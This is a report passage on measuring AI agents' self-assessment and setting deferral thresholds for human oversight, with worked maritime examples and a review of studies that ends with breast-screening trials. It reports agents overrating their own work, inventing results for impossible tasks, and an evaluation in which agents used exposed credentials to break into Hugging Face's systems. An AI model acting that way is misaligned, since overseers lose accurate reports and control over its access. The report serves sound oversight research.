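Agent A has a single bin, in which confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its calibration error is 0. All 2,100 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Agent B is underconfident by 10 percentage points on its successes and overconfident by 60 points on its failures. Its calibration error is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. But it gives every success a higher confidence than every failure, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.115.

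Only agent B's confidence is useful for routing work. A threshold of 75% sends the 30 tasks it would fail to the operator and leaves it the 70 it does well. With agent A, any threshold up to 70% leaves every task with the agent, and any higher threshold sends every task to the operator. Agent A's perfectly calibrated 70% can help a commander decide whether to deploy the agent, but it can't help the operator choose which vessel to check.

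No real agent separates its successes and failures as cleanly as agent B. AUROC also depends on the mix of cases, since an agent can score well just because the test combines trivial vessels with impossible ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy from psychology. Psychologists estimate how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones (meta-d′), then divide that by the person's ability at the task (d′). The ratio helps compare the self-knowledge of agents with different levels of skill. For routing, ordinary AUROC on a realistic mix of vessels is closer to what the team needs.

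### Why recalibration cannot add discrimination

Recalibration replaces a stated confidence with the success rate of earlier cases at that confidence. For agent B, 90% becomes 100% and 60% becomes 0%, which removes all its calibration error. Agent A states 70% for all 100 tasks, which is already the right average, and any formula would change all 100 values to the same new number. *Platt scaling*, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve to past results. As long as the curve rises, the cases stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

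The Brier score shows this more exactly. When all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall rate p, plus p × (1 − p). For agent A that is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and for agent B it is 0.115 − 0.21 + 0.21. Recalibration can reduce the first term to zero, but increasing the second requires new information about the individual case.

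Something very close to agent A occurs in practice. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested a small coding model that solved 22.5% of a set of command-line tasks. After recalibration, a confidence score based on the model's text probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. Its Brier score of 0.175 was almost exactly what a constant answer of 22.5% would get. Other estimators on the same runs had higher calibration errors but AUROCs between 0.650 and 0.727, so a buyer who looked only at calibration would have picked the one score that couldn't separate solved tasks from failed ones.

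AUROC can mislead too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines a small agent that acts in a simulated household and reports its confidence at every step. Over all steps in a 64-task trial, its AUROC was a respectable 0.784, but at the first step the agent reported a confidence of exactly 0.50 for every task. Successful and failed runs differ in length, so a score based only on the number of steps taken can achieve the same AUROC as a real confidence signal. The remedy is to test the estimate at the point when somebody would have to act on it.

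### What Kaddour and colleagues found

A team needs to know how well capable agents do on work of realistic length. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming jobs that require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same models then estimated the probability of success.

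Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the partial attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. In a variant of this last stage, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
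| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, whereas only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. Overconfidence is worse for a team than underconfidence, because the agent keeps tasks it will fail instead of handing them over.

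The estimates also scored worse than a constant guess set at each model's true success rate. That guess would earn Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, while the best scores from the estimates made before and after the work were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all with the bug-finding prompt. The true success rate is known only in hindsight, but an organisation could approximate it by testing the agent on a sample of its own tasks.

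Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the agent had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent. In one task, on a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named an unfamiliar setting as the main risk. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing the finished code, but the code failed.

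The evidence for the difference is weak, though the explanation is attractive. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's AUROC of 0.62 and 0.46 to 0.70 for its AUROC of 0.58. These intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. All three models show the same order, but they attempted the same 100 tasks, so their results aren't three independent confirmations.

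During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about equally on successes and failures, so a drop was not a good signal for calling in a person. Claude's mean estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, which left it underconfident by the last check, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 on the tasks it failed. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

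The bug-finding prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that turned out to fail. The bug-finding reviewer traced the program further, found that another function would still leave out the data, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

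The prompt lowered GPT's confidence by 11 or 12 points whether the agent succeeded or failed. Kaddour and colleagues got a far better calibration error by applying Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates (0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt). But those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so recalibration presumably pulled most of them towards 35%, which produced something like agent A. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that looking for bugs added information, but those differences weren't statistically significant either.

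The study also weakens the case for relying on agreement among models. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. On the maritime watch, three language models that agree a vessel is friendly may all be wrong for the same reason.

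### Newer models

The three models have since had several successors, but no exact replication with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest evidence comes from *AgentTime*, a study mainly about how agents manage time. In preliminary experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and score their own work from 0 to 100, then compared those scores with the results of hidden tests.

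Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and the scores they gave themselves had little relation to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But when Sol and Opus 5 failed at rebuilding the PHP language, both gave themselves around 70%, and their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

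A change from overconfidence to underconfidence doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. An agent that habitually answers "about 85" looks overconfident when its work scores 60 and underconfident when its work scores 97. The self-scores also estimate the quality of a result, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for the probability of complete success. Both studies still imply that an operator can't rely on a correction for one model's bias when the supplier releases the next version.

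Results outside programming are no more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeated analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequency when the data contained a real effect, and 0.18 when they did not. Most of its estimates were between 30 and 70, so it hedged without separating stable conclusions from fragile ones.

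### New conditions

A good test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose that on ordinary watches the agent is right about 90% of the vessels it rates at 90% and 60% of those it rates at 60% (all figures in this example are invented). In fog, these rates fall to 75% and 45%. The ratings are now too high, but the agent is still right more often about the vessels it rates higher, so the operator still gets the ones it is more likely to misjudge. Then an opponent disguises hostile ships as rescue vessels. Because they look harmless, the agent rates them at 90%, and the success rate for that group falls to 30%, below that of the 60% group. Both calibration and discrimination have now failed, and the agent hands over the vessels it is more likely to judge correctly while keeping those it is more likely to get wrong.

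*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 mostly older language models and found that their self-knowledge transferred little between tasks. On questions that combined two fields, every model had a mean confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. In a set of 11 models, accuracy in a field was only weakly correlated (0.019 to 0.175) with confidence on other tasks that implicitly required the same skill.

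*Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports a more hopeful result: an estimator trained on several datasets had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on an unfamiliar benchmark. This is a good reason to try such an estimator, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimator will work against an opponent who studies the agent and designs new conditions to fool it.

### When the warning changes nothing

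An agent may detect a problem and carry on anyway. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) connects this failure to Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control, which this report calls self-assessment without self-regulation. Even a perfect AUROC doesn't help if the agent's low estimate for vessel 17 never leads it to defer.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent knows its limits by taking tasks it could complete and changing them so that it can't. In one version, the agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Other versions contain contradictory requirements, or a trap that becomes visible only after the work has begun. The unchanged tasks are controls, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get full marks.

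An agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%). In only 26 of the tasks (40.6%), it also stopped on its own, avoided inventing a result and gave the right reason. The 44-point gap is alarming, but some of it may come from tasks where the agent stopped and gave the wrong reason. That failure is much less dangerous for the operator than inventing six missing records.

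Chen and colleagues also cite OpenAI's investigation of a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. One agent acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

Giving agents more information about their weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough. Wang measured how often models went ahead and got the answer wrong in fields where they were known to be weak. The rate was 60.0% without help and 60.5% when the models saw their own past scores. It fell to 51.4% when they were also told how to use the scores, and to 14.3% when outside software used the scores to decide for them whether to go ahead.

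The last figure needs care because software that removes tasks from a weak model will reduce that model's failures almost by definition. Also, 38.7% of the tasks it removed were ones the model would have handled without such a failure. A fairer measure is the success rate of the whole system, which rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a fallible helper who solved about half of the tasks passed on. Wang's paper gives the fall in confident failures as 76% in one place and 62% in another, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between scores alone and enforced routing.

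Developers can also change the *harness*, the prompts and software around a model. Chen and colleagues ran an automated search for harnesses that made the agent stop at impossible tasks. The score on impossible command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%, but the search had used those same tasks to select the harness. On fresh customer-service tasks, a harness selected in the same way left the score at 25.0%, while success on tasks that could be completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A harness selected for both abilities kept success on those tasks at 59.4% and scored 31.3% on the impossible ones, a gain of two tasks out of 32 on a single run each.

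Chen and colleagues give the agent no credit when the harness writes the message that abandons a task. Without this rule, 53 of 64 such messages in one test would have counted as successes. The rule is right for measuring the agent, but a team designer can be less strict, because the operator receives vessel 17 whether the agent or the software passes it on. A plain rule in the surrounding software, such as "below the threshold, pass the vessel on", is probably the safer choice, as it doesn't rely on the agent to follow its own warning. The agent still has to produce the warning, and its estimate has to distinguish tasks it can complete from those it can't.

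### A test procedure for the maritime watch

The following procedure tests the agent before anyone lets it defer. A separate test with people is needed to see how operators use the displayed confidence. The choice of threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is.

1. **Define success and the moment of the estimate.** Success here means that the label matches the vessel's true features, including any the sensors missed. Record the estimate just before the agent would enter or defer the label, and have the agent produce a label even when it would defer, so that there is an outcome to score.

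2. **Collect enough failures.** Kaddour and colleagues had 35 successes in GPT's 100 tasks, and their interval for AUROC was 0.25 wide. An agent that mislabels 5% of vessels has to label 700 to produce 35 failures. Vessels in the same scenario share sensors and weather, so compute the intervals by resampling whole scenarios. Run some scenarios several times as well, because one success doesn't show that the agent would succeed again.

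3. **Keep the data separate.** Use one set of scenarios to build the estimate, another to recalibrate it and a third to test it. Otherwise the test may reward the agent for cases it has already seen.

4. **Report all the measures.** Give the success rate, calibration error, Brier score and AUROC, with intervals, before and after recalibration. Set the Brier score beside p × (1 − p), which a constant answer would earn.

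5. **Try a simpler predictor.** Count the missing sensor readings for each vessel and see how well that alone predicts errors. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts an agent's success on coding tasks from features of the task and the agent, without asking the agent at all. If the self-assessment does no better than such a predictor, use the predictor.

6. **Check what the self-assessment costs.** *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% between its lightest and heaviest methods of reporting uncertainty. Run the agent with and without its self-assessment and compare the labels.

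7. **Change the conditions one at a time.** Damage a sensor, add fog, disguise hostile ships and increase the number of changes. Report each condition separately, because an average over all of them could hide the one in which the order of the estimates reverses.

8. **Test whether the agent acts on its estimate.** Make pairs of vessels that differ only in whether the available readings settle the label. The agent should label one and defer the other, with the right missing reading as its reason. Then ask it once to reconsider. Chen and colleagues score this as the share of wrong judgements it corrects minus the share of right ones it abandons, so an agent that gives in to every challenge gains nothing.

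9. **Replay the routing.** For several possible thresholds, count how many wrong labels would have gone to the operator, how many would have stayed with the agent, and how many correct labels she would have received unnecessarily. Look at the busiest minutes separately, since she can't review ten deferrals at once.

10. **Decide what the agent may do, and repeat the test after every update.** If the interval for AUROC includes 0.5, the test hasn't shown that the estimate can choose vessels for the operator. Until a better estimate is available, divide the vessels by a fixed rule, for example by giving her every vessel with a missing reading that could change its label.

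## Set when the agent acts, asks or hands over

Once testers know how reliable the agent's self-assessment is, the commander can choose a threshold above which the agent labels a vessel itself. A short calculation can account for how good the operator is, how much harm a wrong label does and how much of her time a handover takes, all of which a round number such as 90% ignores.

Suppose the agent is right about a vessel with probability p, and the operator with probability q. A wrong label costs L, whoever enters it. A handover costs c, which covers the operator's time, including the seconds she needs to catch up on a vessel she hasn't been watching. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it hands over, the team pays c and still bears the operator's errors, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q)L. The agent should act when

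(1 − p)L < c + (1 − q)L

which simplifies to

p > q − c/L

With the invented values q = 0.90, L = 100 and c = 5, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The team's expected loss from a handover is 5 + 10 = 15. If the agent has a 0.80 chance of being right, the expected loss from acting is 20, so it should hand over. At 0.87 the expected loss from acting is 13, so the agent should keep control of the vessel even though the operator is slightly more accurate.

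As errors become more serious, c/L shrinks and the threshold approaches q, but it never exceeds q. If a commander, out of caution, requires the agent to be 99% sure when the operator is right 90% of the time, each handover at 95% confidence doubles the chance of a wrong label, from 5% to 10%, and also uses the operator's time.

The agent can also ask a question while keeping control of the vessel. Suppose asking adds a loss of 2 and the answer raises the agent's chance of being right to 0.88. The remaining chance of error adds an expected loss of 12, for a total of 14, which is less than the 15 for a handover. The agent should now act if its chance of being right without asking is above 0.86, and otherwise ask.

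With these figures the agent never hands over, but only because an answer always helps so much. If a question costs a and its answer raises the agent's chance of success to r, asking is better than handing over when r > q − (c − a)/L. That threshold is 0.87 here. If a damaged sensor has left several readings missing, one answer might raise the agent's chance of success to only 0.80. Asking would then cost 22, and the agent should hand over. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much an answer would help as well as how likely it is to be right now.

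### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the agent reports 0.90 confidence when its true success rate is 0.60. It acts because 0.90 is above the threshold, and the expected cost is 40. Asking would have cost 14, so the team loses an average of 26 on every such vessel. Underconfidence leads to a smaller loss. An agent that reports 0.80 confidence but is right 95% of the time asks at a cost of 14 when acting would have had an expected cost of 5, so the team loses 9. Most tested agents are overconfident, so the mistake with the larger loss is also the more common one.

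*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. It also proves that, with the threshold at the break-even point, the average loss from wrong estimates is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. In the example, the gap of 0.30 gives a limit of 30, and the actual loss compared with a handover is 25.

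Shaikh concludes that developers gain more from better estimates than from a cleverer rule. In a simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the small model's failures produced the same signals as its successes. The model also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because some of the tasks it was failing looked safe to keep.

A perfectly calibrated estimate can still be useless for choosing vessels, as agent A's constant 70% was. Shaikh therefore treats a large calibration error as proof of a problem, but doesn't treat a small one as proof of safety, and recommends the Brier score as the target.

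### Unequal errors, limited time and hard cases

A single L is too simple if labelling a hostile ship friendly is much worse than labelling a harmless one suspect. Suppose the first error causes a loss of 500 and the second a loss of 20. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the "uncertain" label and questions. Let h be the probability that the ship is hostile. The operator is right 90% of the time about either kind of ship, and a handover still adds a loss of 5.

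| Choice | Expected cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Label it friendly | 500h | h is below 1.5% |
| Hand over | 5 + 0.1 × (500h + 20(1 − h)) = 7 + 48h | h is between 1.5% and 19% |
| Label it suspect | 20(1 − h) | h is above 19% |

The agent needs two thresholds, and they are far from symmetrical. The upper one is a 20% chance that a vessel is hostile. At that point the agent calls the vessel suspect, so many of its suspects will be harmless. That is fine if people only take a closer look at suspects. If they send an armed boarding party, the penalty for a false alarm may be 200, and the upper threshold rises to 76%. The commander can't set the thresholds sensibly until he knows what other people will do with the labels.

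The operator's limited time changes the rule too. Suppose six vessels change at once, and the agent's chances of being right about them are 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. All six are below 0.85, but she has time for only three. She should get the three with the largest (q − p)L, which measures how much she improves the result. If q and L are the same for every vessel, those are the three with the lowest p.

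Raising the handover cost c from 5 to 25 has the same effect, since it lowers the threshold to 0.65. The software could raise c as vessels queue up. With a fixed threshold, a surge sends her the most work when she has the least time. She is probably also less accurate when rushed. If q drops to 0.80 while c is 25, the threshold falls to 0.55, and the agent should keep even the vessel at 0.60.

The most common mistake in applying the rule may be using the wrong q. It should be the operator's success rate on the vessels she would receive, which are often hard for everyone. When Shaikh tried two real language models on 257 programming tasks, the larger one solved 80.9% of them, but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the smaller one failed. A person and a classifier probably share fewer weaknesses than two models from the same family, but both do worse in fog.

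Suppose the operator is right about only 60% of vessels in fog. The threshold falls to 0.55. An agent with a 0.50 chance of being right should still hand over, because the expected loss is 45 instead of 50, but neither choice is good. The team needs another option, such as marking the vessel "unresolved" until a drone has looked at it, which would be better than both if its expected loss were 20.

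### From the reject option to learned deferral

Long before AI agents existed, engineers studied machines that could reject a case instead of deciding it. Shaikh traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on pattern recognition analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejection, and the machine rejects a case when the expected penalty for its best guess is higher. The rule doesn't model whoever handles the rejected cases, so it works best when that person is nearly always right.

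In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research weighed expected benefits against expected harms to decide when software should help a user schedule meetings. The software read the user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted help. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was intermediate, and acted if it was high. This is often called a mixed-initiative rule because either the person or the software may take the next step.

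Both approaches leave open what happens if the person doesn't answer. In the early 2000s Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe proposed *transfer-of-control strategies*, in which the agent plans a sequence of handovers in advance. An office assistant might ask its user whether to cancel a meeting and wait a while for an answer. If none comes, it would postpone the meeting to gain time, and if there is still no answer, decide for itself.

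The chance that the operator won't respond can remove most of the benefit of a handover. Suppose an agent has a 0.80 chance of being right, and acting has an expected loss of 20. A handover has a loss of 15 if the operator responds. If she doesn't, the agent enters its own label late, for a total loss of 25. With a 40% chance of no response, the expected loss from trying a handover is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19, so it saves only 1 instead of 5.

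In *learning to defer*, developers train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The training loss counts the classifier's errors on each case the system keeps, and the expert's errors plus a penalty for deferring on each case it hands over. The classifier can then be inaccurate on cases the expert handles well, because the system can defer them. If the operator always recognises whalers, for example, training might fit a ship classifier to the patterns she misses instead of to whalers.

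This method needs records of what people decided on the same cases. A team using Cognitive Shadow would have them, since that program learns from people's decisions. But the method divides the work to suit the people in the records, so a new operator who can't recognise a whaler would still be sent all the whalers.

### Stopping partway through a task

An agent guiding a drone towards a ship for ten minutes can act, ask or hand over at any moment, but it may do better to wait. Suppose its chance of being right is 0.70, and the next camera image is equally likely to raise that to 0.95 or lower it to 0.45. Ignoring the option to ask, the expected loss is 30 for acting now and 15 for handing over now. Waiting adds a loss of 1, but the agent can then act at an expected loss of 5 if its chance of being right rises, or hand over at 15 if it falls. These average 10, so the total expected loss from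 waiting is 11.

The expected value of the agent's estimate is 0.70 before and after the image, so waiting doesn't make the agent more confident on average, but it lets the agent choose differently in the two cases. Shaikh treats this as *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of when to stop collecting evidence and decide. The small model's software keeps a running estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be right. Each new piece of evidence raises or lowers the estimate depending on how often it appears in successful runs compared with failed ones.

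A short-sighted rule compares only a handover now with finishing the task alone. Its threshold is

q − c/L + (steps left × cost per step)/L

which is highest at the start, when most of the work still lies ahead. In a simulated task of 40 steps, the small model had a 60% chance of success and the larger one 90%. The rule's first threshold was 0.828, so the small model handed over 62% of its tasks after a single step. It reached an accuracy of 93.4% and handed over 68% of tasks in all.

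The optimal policy takes into account evidence that could still arrive. Shaikh calculated it backwards from the last step, checking at each step whether another piece of evidence was worth gathering. Its threshold stayed below 0.1 for most of the task and jumped to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. The policy reached 96.0% with only 40% of tasks handed over. But Shaikh designed the simulation to fit the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics but can't show that real agents behave this way.

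The test with real models used a simpler rule with a constant threshold of 0.5. The small model handed over 37% of the programming tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. The pair also generated slightly less text than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned failing attempts early. When the small model finished each answer before deciding whether to hand over, the pair solved 75.0% but generated 41% more text than the small model alone.

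Those savings are smaller than they look because the larger model's text costs more to generate. The test also covered only one pair of models and one kind of task. The running estimate was barely better than chance at the start, with an AUROC of 0.51, and reached 0.76 by the end, so an agent that stops early has to rely on its weakest estimates. A larger model can also read a half-finished attempt in seconds, but an operator who takes over a drone in mid-flight must work out where it is and why.

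### Training the agent to choose

A developer can also train an agent to choose without calculating a threshold. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call the result a metacognitive policy in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*. In their system, three language-model agents work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, every agent endorses another agent's solution, writes a new one, or defers to an expert and adopts the expert's answer.

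The reward is 1 for a right answer, minus a small penalty for writing a new solution or a larger one for deferring. An agent can expect a reward of p if it endorses a solution and q minus the deferral penalty if it defers. The best policy is therefore the basic rule with L = 1 and c equal to the deferral penalty, although the agent never has to state p.

Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the software tries all the available actions in the same situation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely in future. In the outer loop, the expert's worked solutions become training examples, so that the agents may not need to defer on similar problems again. Yang and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics (GSM8K), contest mathematics (AMC) and general knowledge (MMLU). These are the results with a small Llama model:

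| | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival system, without an expert | 84.9% | 20.5% | 69.9% |
| With an expert, before training | 88.2% (defers 29%) | 33.3% (defers 24%) | 68.3% (defers 19%) |
| After the inner loop only | 88.4% (defers 26%) | 32.5% (defers 20%) | 70.5% (defers 15%) |
| After both loops | 89.9% (defers 17%) | 35.8% (defers 12%) | 73.6% (defers 5%) |

On the two mathematics tests, the system had most of its advantage over rival systems before any training, presumably because the rivals had no expert to consult. Learning when to defer changed accuracy very little, though it led to somewhat fewer deferrals. Learning from the expert's solutions helped more, and raised the model's accuracy when working alone from 72.8% to 82.1% on GSM8K. The results are better evidence that agents can learn from an expert's answers than that they have learned when to ask.

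The "human expert" was another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini. It always answered, never got tired and had no other vessels to watch. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty for deferring that worked best in validation, so the penalty doesn't reflect how much of a person's time deferring would take.

When an agent follows a trained policy, the developer has to retrain it if the value placed on the operator's time changes during a watch. Shaikh therefore recommends keeping the estimate separate from the threshold, which software can recalculate almost at once. A visible estimate also lets people check why the agent handed over control.

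### When the agent asks and nobody checks

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives the person a choice as well. At every step the agent either acts ("play") or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or checks ("oversee"). If the agent asks and the person checks, she can replace its proposed action or shut it down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, including when the agent asks and she trusts it. She can't override an agent that chooses to act. This rule is meant to represent settings where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible. The maritime operator, who can reverse a label, has more power than she does.

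Overman and Bayati study when an agent can act more freely without making the person worse off. They assume the two are in a *potential game*, where a player who changes their own behaviour changes their payoff by the same amount as one shared quantity, the potential. Each player's payoff is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does.

Suppose the agent gains by acting at a step where it used to ask. Its remainder hasn't changed, so the potential must have risen. The person gains the same amount through the potential, but her remainder may have changed, because it depends on the agent's behaviour. Overman and Bayati therefore also assume that her remainder doesn't fall when the agent asks less. If both assumptions hold, a change that benefits the agent can't harm her.

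The added assumption could easily fail while an operator is keeping watch. If the agent's questions keep her alert and in practice, she loses some of that alertness and practice when they stop, and the agent's payoff may not reflect the loss.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person identical payoffs, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and checking. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other. The hard part is making a person's interests match an agent's reward. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, as in their first experiment, this bound is 400κ, which is too loose to be reassuring.

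Identical payoffs don't guarantee good coordination either. If the operator never checks, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing. If the agent never asks, the operator's checks are wasted. So at a dangerous step, the agent could settle into acting and the operator into trusting, because neither can improve matters by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is one that uses the least possible oversight and in which neither player can do better by a change that keeps the arrangement safe. Their proof doesn't guarantee that two learners will find it.

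In their experiments, the learners found safe arrangements. In the first, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the experimenters put lava on it. The simulated person could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one, yet unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates software, for example to give guests access to a smart lock when it isn't clear who is invited. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

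The overseer in the second experiment was also a language model, and it learned alongside the agent from the same reward. No navy could train a human operator through thousands of simulated disasters, and she may learn to ignore all the agent's questions if too many are unnecessary. A designer can make this less dangerous by changing the rules. If she doesn't answer a question about vessel 17, the vessel should stay marked "unchecked" instead of receiving the agent's proposed label as if she had approved it. The agent should also be able to see whether she is free before it asks.

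### Evidence from breast screening

Unlike these experiments, breast screening involves real professionals whose decisions have consequences. In the Swedish and German programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-ray images. Both countries have tested software that helps decide how much human attention an examination gets.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

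*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the other 10%, the average was about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of two. That is a 45% cut, close to the reported 44.3% fall in workload. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

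Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct result (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

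MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two on most examinations. It can't show how much the routing contributed to the extra detections, since the radiologists also had decision support. The routing also uses a risk score, which differs from a self-assessment. Even if the software rates an examination as almost certain to show cancer, MASAI sends it to two radiologists because the stakes are high.

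The German study, PRAIM, is closer to deferral by confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged examinations as normal when it was confident that they were. If it was confident that an examination was suspicious but the radiologist judged it normal, an alert called the safety net prompted the radiologist to look again. The software gave no assessment of the rest, and two radiologists still read every examination.

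The study covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

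In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, so the study was not randomised. Some read the "normal" examinations with the software and then switched to their usual program for the others, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data, giving most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but they can't fully replace random assignment.

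The evidence on workload is weaker than MASAI's. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds over untagged ones. But Eisemann and colleagues could measure times only in the AI group, and clear images are probably quicker to read anyway. They also calculated that leaving the "normal" examinations unread would cut reading by 56.7% and still keep detection 16.7% higher than without AI, but no programme in the study worked this way.

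The basic rule can help judge that proposal. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or about one in 7,700. Reading them all is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 7,700 times as bad as having radiologists read one examination. Those readings also led to 1,885 women without cancer being called back, which counts against reading them all. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed don't affect the comparison, because reading didn't find them.

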